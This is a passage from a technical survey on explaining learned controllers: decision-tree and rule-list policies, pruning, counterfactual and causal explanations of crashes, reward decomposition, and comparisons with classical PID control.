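For a fixed total, the product of the sides is largest when they are all equal, so the volume of the box is at most (2ε/n)^n. The leaves together must fill a cube of volume 2^n. The number of leaves is therefore at least

2^n / (2ε/n)^n = (n/ε)^n.

With two inputs and ε = 0.05, this is 40² = 1,600 leaves. With four inputs, it is 80⁴, or about 41 million, even though the formula fits on one line. A better learning algorithm cannot reduce these counts, because a grid of equal boxes already achieves the bound whenever n/ε is a whole number.

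The bound assumes that the tolerance applies across the whole cube. A controller that keeps the system near one operating point visits only a small part of the cube, and a tree that is accurate only there can be much smaller. The bound is also a poor measure of how hard it is to compute a single command. In the grid with 41 million leaves, 28 comparisons are enough to find any command, though adding four numbers is still easier.

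A small change to the language, letting a test compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, removes most of the leaves. The tree can then cut the range of the sum, from −n to n, into slices of width 2ε, so it needs only n/ε leaves, which is 40 for two inputs and 80 for four. If the leaves may contain formulas, one leaf is enough.

Formulas, by contrast, handle abrupt switching poorly. A tree can describe the heating controller with a few comparisons, but no polynomial, however long, can keep its error below half the height of a jump. Trees are also larger than necessary when a controller makes several independent decisions. The heating tree describes two separate thermostats, which need only two rules. Ten heaters on ten thermostats would need only ten rules, but a tree whose leaves each set all the heaters would need 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. A leaf count alone therefore cannot show that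 a controller is complicated, because a tree may be the wrong notation for it.

### From large tables to small trees

The heating tree came out of dtControl, a tool that converts lookup tables into decision trees. Other programs compute the tables, which list the commands that meet a requirement for every state on a grid. These controllers are not learned, but they pose the same problem of reading a policy that is far too large to inspect. To build a tree, dtControl starts with all the states and looks for the test that makes the commands on each side as uniform as possible. It measures uniformity by the entropy

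−Σ p_u log p_u,

where p_u is the share of states with command u. It then treats each side in the same way until every leaf has a single label. Most machine learning stops earlier, so that the tree generalises to new data. Here the tree must reproduce the table exactly, because only then does the proof about the table also cover the tree.

An exact copy is often still too large. For the heating system, it has 8,649 leaves. The tool obtains the tree with four leaves by using a freedom in the table, which permits several commands in many states. At each node, a procedure called MaxFreq gives every state whichever of its permitted commands is the most common at that node, and then chooses the test. Ashok and colleagues report these results for trees with single-variable tests:

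| Controller | States in the table | Leaves, all permitted commands kept | Leaves, one command per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| Heating, ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 115 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | not applicable |

The aircraft's table permits only one command in each state, so the tool has no choice to make. Even with tests on weighted sums, the aircraft's tree has 407,523 leaves. If a table permits several commands, the way the tool chooses among them can greatly change the size of the tree. When Ashok and colleagues chose at random among the permitted commands for cruise control, the tree grew from 987 nodes to 382,737, because neighbouring states no longer shared a command.

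The smallest trees can be informative. The heating tree reads the temperature in only two rooms, so the building needs two sensors instead of ten. But a tree with one command per state keeps only some of the commands that the table permits. This preserves a guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state, but it may not preserve a guarantee that the system eventually reaches a goal. For example, the tool might always choose a permitted command that leaves the state unchanged.

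Performance can also suffer. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) returns to the cruise control example, in which a car must never hit the car in front but should stay close to it. The tree with two leaves only ever slows the car to its minimum speed. This is safe, but the car does not keep up with the traffic. Anyone who read this tree as an explanation of the original table would wrongly conclude that the table never lets the car accelerate.

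The remedy was a richer set of tests. A tree with tests derived from the equations of motion has 11 nodes, keeps every permitted command and performs optimally. The user supplies templates for such tests, for example

d + (v_o − v_f) · c₀ > c₁,

where d is the gap, v_o the speed of the user's own car and v_f the speed of the car in front. The program finds suitable values for the constants c₀ and c₁. If c₀ is −2, the left side is the gap two seconds from now at the present speeds, which means something to a driver. An automatically chosen weighted sum usually has no such meaning. The tool therefore lets users favour simple tests, for instance by accepting a weighted sum only if it separates the commands at least twice as well as the best test on one variable.

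Ashok and colleagues say that the 11-node tree was clear enough for them to find a bug in the original model. Finding a bug is better evidence of understanding than a node count, but these readers were experts who had built the tree themselves.

### Merging repeated branches

A decision tree often repeats the same group of tests. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) merges these copies. It starts from binary decision diagrams, an established way to store large yes-or-no functions compactly. These work like trees, but their branches can rejoin, so identical parts appear only once. However, they usually test single bits, and the bits of a temperature reading mean nothing to most people. Such a diagram may need five tests to confirm that a temperature is at most 19.

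A predicate decision diagram keeps the tests of a learned tree, such as "temperature ≤ 19", and treats each as a yes-or-no variable. The construction has five steps:

1. Learn a decision tree from the controller and collect its tests.
2. Put the tests in a fixed order and build a diagram that merges identical parts.
3. Try other orders and keep one that makes the diagram smaller.
4. Remove impossible paths, for example one on which the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20.
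5. Simplify the diagram further by ignoring states that the original controller does not cover.

On standard benchmarks, the new diagrams were on average 77% smaller than the bit-level ones, while decision trees were 73% smaller. In half of the cases, the new diagrams were no larger than the corresponding tree. Their advantage over trees is modest because a tree can use the most useful test in each branch, whereas a diagram must keep its tests in a fixed order to allow merging.

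Chakraborty and colleagues argue that merging makes a controller easier to understand, much as avoiding duplicated code makes a program easier to understand. That seems right for someone reading the whole policy, but it may be wrong for someone asking when the controller issues a certain command. In a tree, the tests on the path to a leaf form one complete condition for that leaf's command. In a diagram, many paths may lead to the same command, and the reader has to trace all of them back. The experiments measured size, so they cannot settle which effect is stronger.

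### Searching for a small policy from the start

One can search for a small controller directly instead of shrinking a finished one. Standard tree learning does this badly because it chooses one test at a time and never revises earlier choices. Suppose the right command is "left" when two inputs have the same sign and "right" otherwise, and the states are spread evenly over a square centered on zero. A tree with three tests and four leaves represents this rule exactly. But no single test on either input improves the first guess, because both sides of any threshold still contain equal shares of the two commands. The useful split at zero therefore scores no better than any other.

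SYMPOL, Marton's method of training trees directly, adjusts all of a tree's tests together by gradient descent. Gradient descent relies on how a small change in a threshold affects the result, but in a tree with sharp splits a small change usually has no effect. SYMPOL therefore uses the sharp splits to compute commands but treats them as smooth when computing the corrections.

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, use an evolutionary search over lists of rules. The controller goes down the list and applies the first rule whose conditions all hold. The search begins with 200 random lists, changes and recombines the best ones, and scores each by

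average reward − λ × (number of predicates).

The constant λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 2, for example, an extra comparison is worth keeping only if it adds at least two points of reward. Users can also cap the number of rules.

For the cart and pole, the search found a single rule with two predicates: push right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise push left. The rule earned the maximum reward of 500. But the search scores each list on only five runs, and five perfect runs are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 45%.

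Shahnazari and colleagues also tested the method on two harder tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Five rules with seven predicates averaged −88.7, where higher is better and −110 counts as success. In Acrobot, where the controller swings up a two-part pendulum, three rules with seven predicates averaged −75.1. The rules scored higher than a neural network on both tasks, but the network's MountainCar score of −108.2 only just passed the threshold, so it was not a strong baseline.

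The printed rules show how misleading a small count can be. This is the whole policy for MountainCar:

1. If the velocity is above 0, push right.
2. Otherwise, if the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, push left.
3. Otherwise, if the position is above 0.30, push right.
4. Otherwise, if the position is below 0.60, push left.
5. Otherwise, if the velocity is above −0.03, push right.
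6. Otherwise, push left.

Rule 5 can never apply, because any state that gets past rule 3 has a position of at most 0.30 and therefore satisfies rule 4. Except in a few extreme states to the right of 0.30, the whole list amounts to pushing the car in the direction it is already moving. The Acrobot list contains one comparison twice, and its last rule gives the same command as the default. If its fourth input is the sine of a joint angle, as in the standard version of the task, the first rule can never apply either, because it requires a value below −4. The list could then be written with two comparisons instead of seven.

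A simplification program could remove such dead rules, but the penalty on predicates was meant to discourage them. Seven predicates looks like a good score, but the count doesn't show that some of the rules are dead.

### Where performance breaks

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measured how the reward changed as trees shrank. They first fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to trained networks, and on some tasks this step alone lowered the reward. The tree for a simulated walking robot earned 1,815 against the network's 3,917, and the one for a running robot earned 5,023 against 8,898. On a swimming robot, the tree and the network both earned 355.

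Their most successful pruning method removes the parts of the tree that the controller uses least:

1. Run the controller and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
4. Keep the change if the reward has not dropped too far since the previous step and is still above a fixed minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

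On most tasks, the reward declined slowly at first and then fell sharply beyond a certain point, which differed from task to task. The tree for the cart and pole could go from eight leaves to six without losing performance. For a simulated lunar lander with continuous thrust, the decline was uneven:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
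| 31 | 168.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better on average than the one with 126, but removing one more leaf lowered the average by 38 points. Some of these differences may be noise, since the reported spread around the averages was 91 to 157 points. Stopping at the first large drop would still be a mistake, because a much smaller tree may perform better.

Average reward can also hide a risk for physical systems. Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each cut because they recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but this check can only protect nodes that matter in the test runs. If a branch handles an emergency that occurs once in 10,000 runs, removing it will hardly ever change the measured reward. The pruned tree would look just as good and be easier to read, but the controller would have lost its response to the emergency.

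### Does a smaller size mean better understanding?

Kohler and colleagues tried to score the readability of policies without asking people. They used imitation to produce about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, trees and small networks. They measured each policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They also measured how long a computer took to produce a command, as a proxy for the effort of computing one by hand.

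Comparing the policies directly would be unfair, because a computer can process a whole network layer in one fast operation that no person could imitate. The researchers therefore rewrote every policy as a program that carries out one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same kind scored almost the same whatever their size. The scores of the rewritten policies broadly matched earlier user studies, which found, for example, that trees are easier to understand than equations and that people judge trees of different sizes differently. No kind of policy offered the best balance of readability and reward on every task.

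The scores agree with earlier studies on broad comparisons between kinds of models. This gives them some support, but it does not show that a policy with half the bytes is easier to understand. People find it harder to multiply 30.830 by a velocity than to compare two numbers, while a computer does both about equally easily. Neither score accounts for what the inputs mean, either.

They cannot register whether a policy has a simple gist, either. One of the programs that Kohler and colleagues print is a linear policy for MountainCar. It computes three scores, one of which is

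0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575,

and issues the command with the highest score. A person would need six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons for each command. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the result is to push left if the velocity is below about −0.009 and right otherwise, except near top speed, where the engine rests. This is almost the same instruction that was buried in the evolved rules: push the way the car is moving. The two policies differ in notation and size, yet one sentence conveys most of what both do. The sentence is also slightly wrong about each of them, so it gains its compactness at some cost in faithfulness.

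None of this work establishes how few leaves or rules an explanation must have for people to understand the controller. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree may be more readable than a smaller one if its tests use clearer quantities, and that user studies are still needed to show which measures track human understanding.

Qian and Zhao timed 30 participants as they worked out a tree's commands by hand for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Their tree also shows the limits of simulatability as a standard, because a participant could get every command right without learning what in the game had led to it. On one path, the reader checks that feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and arrives at action 7. These comparisons are easy, but a network produced the features from the screen image, and Qian and Zhao concede that the features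 have no explicit meaning.

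## What makes an explanation actionable?

An engineer who can work out every one of a controller's commands by hand may still not know what to do about a bad command. Suppose the cart starts two units to the right of the centre with its pole leaning right, and runs off the track. The engineer asks why and learns that the force depended mainly on the pole's angle. This explanation is short and may well be true, but it would also be true of almost any controller that can balance a pole, including one that would have kept the cart on the track, so the engineer still doesn't know what to change.

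An actionable explanation would let the engineer choose the right next step and carry it out. There are several possible steps, and each calls for different information:

| Step | What the engineer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Retrain the controller | Which states it handles badly, and whether better commands exist there |
| Change the reward | Which term of the reward outweighed the others |
| Add a constraint that overrides the controller | When its command is dangerous, and what to issue instead |
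| Edit a rule | Which rule produced the command, if the controller consists of rules |
| Restrict the operational design domain (the declared range of conditions in which the controller is meant to work) | Where the failures begin |

A more useful explanation of the runaway cart might be that the controller loses control whenever the cart starts beyond 1.8 units with the pole leaning outward by more than 0.05 radians. A harder push to the right at the start would have tipped the pole back to the left, and the cart could then have followed it to the centre. Only 12 of 10,000 training runs began in these states. The engineer can add more of these starts to the training runs and retrain. If no sequence of pushes could have saved the cart, retraining would not help, and the engineer should exclude those starts from the operational design domain instead.

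Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge all work on explaining neural networks in this way. They call such work actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, towards a goal other than interpretability itself. They grade it on concreteness, which is how exactly it specifies the action, and on validation, which is how good the evidence is that the action works. "Add starts beyond 1.8 units" is concrete, but it is not validated until the engineer has retrained the controller and run it again. In one of their examples, which scores well on both, Agia and colleagues estimated which demonstrations in a robot's training data harmed its performance, and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

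### Counterfactuals that the system can reach

An engineer can change the state in a counterfactual to learn where the controller would have acted differently, or change the commands to learn whether the run could have gone better. The engineer has to answer the second question before deciding to retrain.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for better commands. They start with a recorded run and look for another run from the same state that earns more reward with commands as close as possible to the original ones. If aᵢ are the original commands and a′ᵢ the new ones, the distance is

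D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ),

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Changing a push of 6 newtons to 5.4 adds about 0.1 to D. Changing a push of 0.1 newtons to 0.7 adds almost 6, although the force changes by the same amount. This relative measure seems reasonable for insulin doses, one of their two test cases, but less so for forces that often pass through zero.

Strictly, even a slight gain in reward would qualify. In practice, a new policy is trained to maximise the reward minus λD, where D is the distance from the original commands and λ sets the penalty for that distance. For a simulated diabetes patient, the recorded insulin doses earned a reward of 12.8 over an hour, and a sequence at a distance of 1.13 from them earned 13.7.

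The method can also require a fixed rule in certain states, such as a doctor's instruction to give 0.03 units of insulin whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. An engineer could use this to test a constraint before adding it. On a simulated lunar lander, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test runs, compared with 61% for running the original policy again. When Dong and colleagues required zero thrust at low sideways speeds, the method's figure fell to 31%. Failing to find a better sequence does not prove that none exists. Because a better sequence comes from a newly trained policy, it shows that the original controller could have done better, but not why it didn't.

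Counterfactual states raise a different problem, because a small change in the inputs may be physically hard to achieve. Suppose the controller would have pushed the other way if the cart had been one unit further left, or if the pole had been turning at −0.5 radians per second instead of 0.5. Each change alters one input by 1. With the usual simulated masses and pole length, a 10-newton push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.3 radians per second in each 0.02-second step, so four pushes would be enough to change it from 0.5 to −0.5. Moving the cart one unit from rest would take more than 20 steps at full force, and the pole would fall before the cart got there.

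In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) judge a counterfactual state by the actions that lead to it. They prefer states that the system can reach in few steps, by actions the controller is likely to choose, and in which the desired command remains likely despite random events. The likelihood of the actions matters because a reachable state can still be misleading. In their example, an agent needs either a red or a blue key to open a door. If the agent always prefers the blue key, saying that it would have gone to the door with the red one is true but gives a false impression of how it behaves.

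RACCER builds a tree of possible futures from the current state and returns, as its counterfactual, the best state in which the controller issues the desired command. In a small grid game whose agent has to shoot a dragon, a generative network used for comparison always produced a counterfactual, but 24% of them were impossible under the rules, and the agent chose the desired action in only 58%. RACCER produced one in 75.4% of cases, and all of these were possible and led to the desired action. Of the 123 cases where it produced none, 80 concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation.

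Explanations that help people predict an agent's actions don't necessarily help them decide what to do with the agent. In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agent's actions with 76% accuracy, compared with 71% for those who saw the network's. But the RACCER group was no better at choosing which of two agents suited a stated goal. It chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 59% for the other group and 50% for guessing. The RACCER group also didn't rate its explanations as significantly more actionable.

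RACCER searches forward from the current state, so it is suited to advice about what to do next. After a crash, an engineer would have to start the search from an earlier point in the run. Gajcin and Dusparic leave counterfactuals about past decisions to future work.

### What caused this crash?

A crash usually has many candidate causes. The simplest way to check one, the but-for test, is to remove it and see whether the crash still happens. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and one match is enough to start the fire, removing either match doesn't prevent the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

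The definition of actual causality that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005 handles such cases. In plain words, an event caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. One can set some other events, perhaps differently from how they went, so that the outcome depends on this event. Without it, the outcome does not occur. With it, the outcome still occurs, even if one holds any of the steps in between as they really went.
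3. No smaller part of the event meets the other conditions by itself.

If one arsonist's match had not been dropped, the fire would have depended on the other match, so each match counts as a cause. The requirement about the steps in between rules out events that would have caused the outcome if something else had not caused it first. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have hit it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, but only because his rock would have hit it. His rock never actually hit the bottle, so his throw is not a cause.

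*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to a simulated car. A neural network uses laser scans of what lies ahead to steer the car along a track with round obstacles. A search program from *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) finds crashes by repeatedly altering the surroundings until the car fails. The explanation of a crash is a sufficient set of obstacles, meaning that these obstacles alone produce the same crash and no smaller subset of them does.

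Researchers had previously used this kind of explanation mainly for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels. Elimelech and colleagues adapt it to the car in three ways. First, they keep the shape of the track fixed and vary only the obstacles, because an obstacle's position has meaning only in relation to the track. Second, the explanation can include only obstacles that the car observed before the crash. Obstacles it never saw can still affect a test, since the car may reach them once others are removed. Third, they count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashed after an obstacle was removed, but into something else, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

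The exhaustive algorithm simulates every subset of the observed obstacles. Ten obstacles require 2^10 = 1,024 runs, and each additional obstacle doubles that number. The faster algorithm first removes obstacles at random many times and records which removals change the crash. It then gives each obstacle a degree of responsibility, 1/k, where k is the number of obstacles in the smallest of these removals that includes it. An obstacle whose removal alone changes the crash scores 1, and one that changes it only when removed together with one other scores 1/2. The algorithm then adds obstacles back to an empty track in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs. It can then search within this set for a smaller one that also reproduces the crash.

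They tested the algorithms on 32 crashes. The table gives the median size of the explanation and the median number of simulation runs, with 200 random removals for the faster algorithm:

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Faster algorithm | Faster algorithm with final search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 obstacles, 64 runs | 5 obstacles, 205 runs | 2 obstacles, 237 runs |
| 9 | 2.5 obstacles, 192 runs | 6 obstacles, 206 runs | 2.5 obstacles, 342 runs |
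| 12 | 3 obstacles, 1,024 runs | 7 obstacles, 207 runs | 3 obstacles, 335 runs |
| 15 | 3 obstacles, 1,152 runs | 7.5 obstacles, 207 runs | 3 obstacles, 399 runs |

The faster algorithm reduces the number of runs only when the scene is crowded and the ranking is reliable. With 100 random removals instead of 200, the version with the final search needed 1,261 runs for 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search.

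A sufficient set helps an engineer reproduce a crash, for example to create similar test cases when crashes are rare. But it does not show how to avoid one, as Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although these two alone would not cause it. They call a set necessary if removing all of it from the full scene changes the outcome but removing only part of it does not. Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient sets, but there may be others without it, so only a simulation can show whether removing it would prevent the crash.

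Yaacov and colleagues tested a similar responsibility-based search for necessary sets on 1,500 failures in two driving simulators. It always needed fewer runs on average than an exhaustive search, but the reduction varied from large (56 runs instead of 232) to slight (324 instead of 340). They then looked for a safe scene close to each failing one by moving only the obstacles in the necessary sets. In the simpler simulator, this always succeeded, as did moving obstacles at random, but it changed the scenes less. On one winding track with 15 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.25, compared with 0.58 for random changes and 0.38 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system's behaviour. In the harder simulator, using the necessary sets also gave the highest success rate.

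Two limits affect what an engineer can do with these sets. Removing a necessary set only needs to change the type of failure, so a set would still count as necessary if the car then hit a different obstacle. The repair also changes the scene instead of the controller. In a warehouse, someone can move the shelves, but on a public road the engineer has to turn the finding into new training scenes or a narrower operational design domain. Neither group of experiments tested whether a controller improved as a result.

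### Which objective drove the choice?

The fault may also lie in the reward. In the first section, the cart earns +1 for each step with the pole upright, minus the cart's distance from the centre and some smaller penalties. At a distance of two units, each step earns about 1 − 2 = −1, so the cart loses points for as long as the run continues there.

Suppose training counted only the next 60 steps. If the controller lets the pole fall after 20 steps near this position, it earns 20 points for keeping the pole up and loses 40 for position, totalling −20. If it keeps the pole up and slowly returns, at an average distance of 1.4 units, it earns 60 points and loses 84, totalling −24, so dropping the pole scores better. An engineer who sees only the totals may conclude that the controller needs more training, but more training with this reward would only reinforce the behaviour.

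Reward decomposition exposes the problem by keeping a separate estimate of future reward for each term c of the reward:

Q(x, u) = Σ Q_c(x, u), summed over all terms c.

The method comes from earlier work on faster learning, but Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), use it for explanation. To explain why the controller prefers one command to another, they subtract one command's estimates from the other's, term by term. In the cart example, dropping the pole gains 44 points on position and loses 40 on staying upright, so the advantage on position alone outweighs the disadvantage. When there are many terms, they report only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

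The engineer can act on this explanation directly by changing the reward. If w is the weight of the position penalty, the controller chooses to drop the pole only while 44w > 40, or w > 0.91. The engineer could lower the weight or add a penalty for falling. But the exact threshold holds only for these two predicted runs. Retraining produces a different policy with different future rewards, so the engineer must then recheck the estimates.

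In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extend the method to continuous commands. They also warn, in effect, against looking only for the largest estimate, because a term that contributes a great deal of reward whatever the controller does has no bearing on its choice. They measure a term's influence by how far the best command would move without it. To save computation, they approximate this by comparing the direction in which training would adjust the command with and without the term.

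They used the decomposed estimates to find several kinds of fault, each with its own remedy. The controller may lack an input that it needs to predict some part of the reward. The estimates may be wrong, in which case the designer can build in background knowledge. Or one penalty may discourage the controller from exploring, so the designer can introduce it gradually. Even so, reward decomposition remains uncommon. Saulières found only 31 works that explain actions by their expected outcomes, and ten of these do so in terms of reward.

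### When a useful explanation is false

An explanation that is not quite true may lead to the wrong repair even if it has led to good ones before, so it is risky to judge explanations only by their usefulness. Juozapaitis and colleagues give an example in a grid world with treasure, gold and cliffs. One learning method, HRA, trains the estimate for each reward term as if the agent would afterwards pursue that term alone. When the agent is directly below the treasure, it repeatedly walks into a wall instead of stepping up, which would collect the treasure and end the run. Its estimates for waiting include both the treasure and the gold, because the gold estimate assumes that the agent will go for the gold next and the treasure estimate assumes that it will go for the treasure.

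These numbers explain the agent's choice, because it picks the action with the highest total, but they are wrong as predictions of what it will earn. An engineer who trusted them might lower the reward for gold, although the fault is in the learning method. The remedy is to update every estimate on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the separate estimates then converge to the correct values when the method stores them in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

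Orgad and colleagues would reply that acting on an explanation tests whether it is true, and they include faithfulness among their criteria. A successful repair does support the explanation, but only weakly by itself. Suppose an engineer believes that the cart fails because the controller neglects angular velocity, adds 1,000 training runs with fast-falling poles, and sees fewer failures. If many of those runs also started near the edge of the track, the starting positions may have caused the improvement. The engineer should therefore also test the effect of adding 1,000 runs chosen at random. Orgad and colleagues ask for such comparisons with simpler methods that use no explanation, and for a check that the repair leaves other behaviour intact.

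### Measuring the difference an explanation makes

The most direct test of actionability is to plant known faults in several controllers and ask engineers to repair them. One group receives the explanation and the recorded runs, the other only the runs. The gain from the explanation is

A = Pr[right step | runs and explanation] − Pr[right step | runs alone].

The experimenter can estimate A from the share of faults each group finds or the share of repairs that still work in new runs, and can also compare how long each group takes. The explanation "The force depended mainly on the pole's angle" would probably score close to zero. A corrected controller handed over without comment would score very well, so a high score, like a pass in Bohlender and Köhl's bug-fixing test, cannot show that anyone understood the controller.

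Such experiments are rare. Elimelech and colleagues counted obstacles and simulation runs, and Gajcin and Dusparic measured predictions, choices between agents and opinions. MacGlashan and colleagues come closer by showing how their diagnoses led to changes in their own agents. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable. Some researchers object to the standard itself. David Bau, for instance, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings allow people to do.

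## How do engineers judge an explanation of a controller?

When a learned controller misbehaves, two kinds of engineer may have to repair it. The control engineer knows the physical process, such as how fast a tank fills, how long a valve lags and what an overshoot will damage. The machine-learning developer knows the training, including the reward, the data, the network and the settings of the learning algorithm. An explanation that helps the developer decide which training runs to add may not help the control engineer understand the plant. Control engineers can also compare the explanation with what they get from a classical controller, whose design provides much of the explanation.

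### What comes with a classical controller

Most classical controllers in the process industries work from a single error e, the difference between the target and the measured value:

u(t) = k_P e(t) + k_I ∫ e dt + k_D de/dt.

A PID controller has three terms, which respond to the present error (proportional), its accumulated past (integral) and its rate of change (derivative). *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, by Hein, Limmer and Runkler of Siemens, cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. Of the regulatory controllers, which hold a quantity at its target, 97% had a PID structure. The figure is old, but it shows that learned controllers have to compete with PID. It doesn't show that engineers chose PID because they could understand it, since PID is also cheap and familiar.

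An air tank shows how much an engineer can read off the gains. Let e be how far the pressure is below its target, in bar, and assume that a command of u raises the pressure by exactly u in one step. With the proportional term alone, u = k e, the next error is

e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t).

With k = 0.5, each step halves the error. The pressure overshoots when k is above 1, swings back and forth forever at k = 2, and swings more and more widely when k is above 2. The engineer can state a stability margin, which is how far the real system can differ from the assumed one before the loop becomes unstable. A controller with k = 0.5 remains stable as long as the compressor is less than four times as strong as assumed. If the measurement arrives one step late, the limit on k falls from 2 to 1, and the compressor must be less than twice as strong as assumed.

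The same equation explains faults. If the factory draws off a steady 0.1 bar per step, the error settles at 0.1/k, or 0.2 bar, instead of returning to zero. The integral term corrects this because it keeps growing until the error is gone.

There are also recipes for retuning. In one by Ziegler and Nichols, the engineer raises the proportional gain until the system oscillates steadily, notes that gain, k_c, and the period of the oscillation, p_c, and then sets

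k_P = 0.6 k_c, k_I = 1.2 k_c / p_c, k_D = 0.075 k_c p_c.

A neural network has no gains that an engineer can tune. Hein and colleagues point out that when training adjusts a value network (one that estimates future reward) to a new experience, its estimates for unrelated situations can also change unpredictably. Developers usually remedy this by retraining on all the data, which a control engineer can't do through manual adjustments.

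Engineers might give up PID because it is linear, treats errors above and below the target alike, and doesn't plan ahead. To start a compressor before demand arrives, a controller needs more than the present error and its history.

One way to give the engineer familiar terms again is to work backwards from what the learned controller does. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (2025) first fits a surrogate to the controller and then applies standard tools of control theory to it. One of these is inverse optimal control, which looks for the cost function that would make the observed commands the best ones. For the tank, let each step cost q e² + u², where q is the weight on the error. The best controller is then proportional, and for k between 0 and 1 the weight works out as

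q = k² / (1 − k).

A policy that behaves like k = 0.5 therefore penalizes an error of one bar half as heavily as a command of one bar. One that behaves like k = 0.9 penalizes the error about eight times as heavily as the command, and an engineer who wants to spare the compressor can object to that. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both leaves the best controller unchanged, so *eXplainable AI for data driven control* fixes the weight on the command at 1. The weights are derived from a surrogate, and they apply to the learned controller only as far as the surrogate agrees with it.

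### Readable, opaque and classical policies on the cart

Hein and colleagues used simulation to compare eight methods of producing a controller for the cart and pole. All eight used the same 10,000 recorded transitions, with no further data from experiments on the cart. The same work also includes an experiment on a real cart.

The penalty for each step was 1 after a failure, 0.1 while the cart was running outside a target region, and 0 inside it. Later steps counted less. Failing at once would give a total penalty of about 32, and surviving without ever reaching the target would give about 3.2. The table lists the average penalties, first on a neural network that had learned to imitate the cart from the recorded data, and then on the simulated cart.

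| Controller | Kind | Penalty on the learned model | Penalty on the simulated cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | Classical | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Two combined PID controllers | Classical | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Search for the best commands at every step | Opaque | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Network that scores each command | Opaque | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Network that issues the command | Opaque | 1.83 | 2.83 |
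| Fuzzy rules using all inputs | Readable | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules using selected inputs | Readable | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Equation | Readable | 1.88 | 2.71 |

The linear quadratic regulator is the controller that minimizes a quadratic cost, like the one for the tank, for a linear model. Fuzzy rules are if-then rules that can apply to a degree, so the controller blends their outputs.

The readable policies did at least as well as the others, which supports Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce performance when the inputs are few and meaningful. The comparison with the classical controllers is less convincing, because each of these was a single design made by hand, while the methods that produced the readable policies searched through populations of candidates. With more tuning by a control engineer, the classical controllers might have performed as well.

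Control engineers may learn more from the third row. The search had by far the lowest penalty on the learned model but the second-worst result on the simulated cart, because it had found commands that suited the model's errors. An explanation that a developer has checked only on the learned model may fail in the same way.

One of the equations, with a penalty of 2.73 on the simulated cart, was

u = 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + x + 0.94ẋ,

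while the linear quadratic regulator used

u = 38.8θ + 10.1θ̇ + 2.8x + 3.9ẋ.

Hein and colleagues observe that the two controllers give angle and angular velocity nearly the same relative weight, with ratios of 3.5 and 3.8. A control engineer could add that, relative to the angle, the learned equation weights the cart's position twice as heavily as the other controller does, so it should push the cart back to the centre more strongly. The engineer could also put the equation's four gains into a linear model of the cart and calculate the stability margins, as for a classical design.

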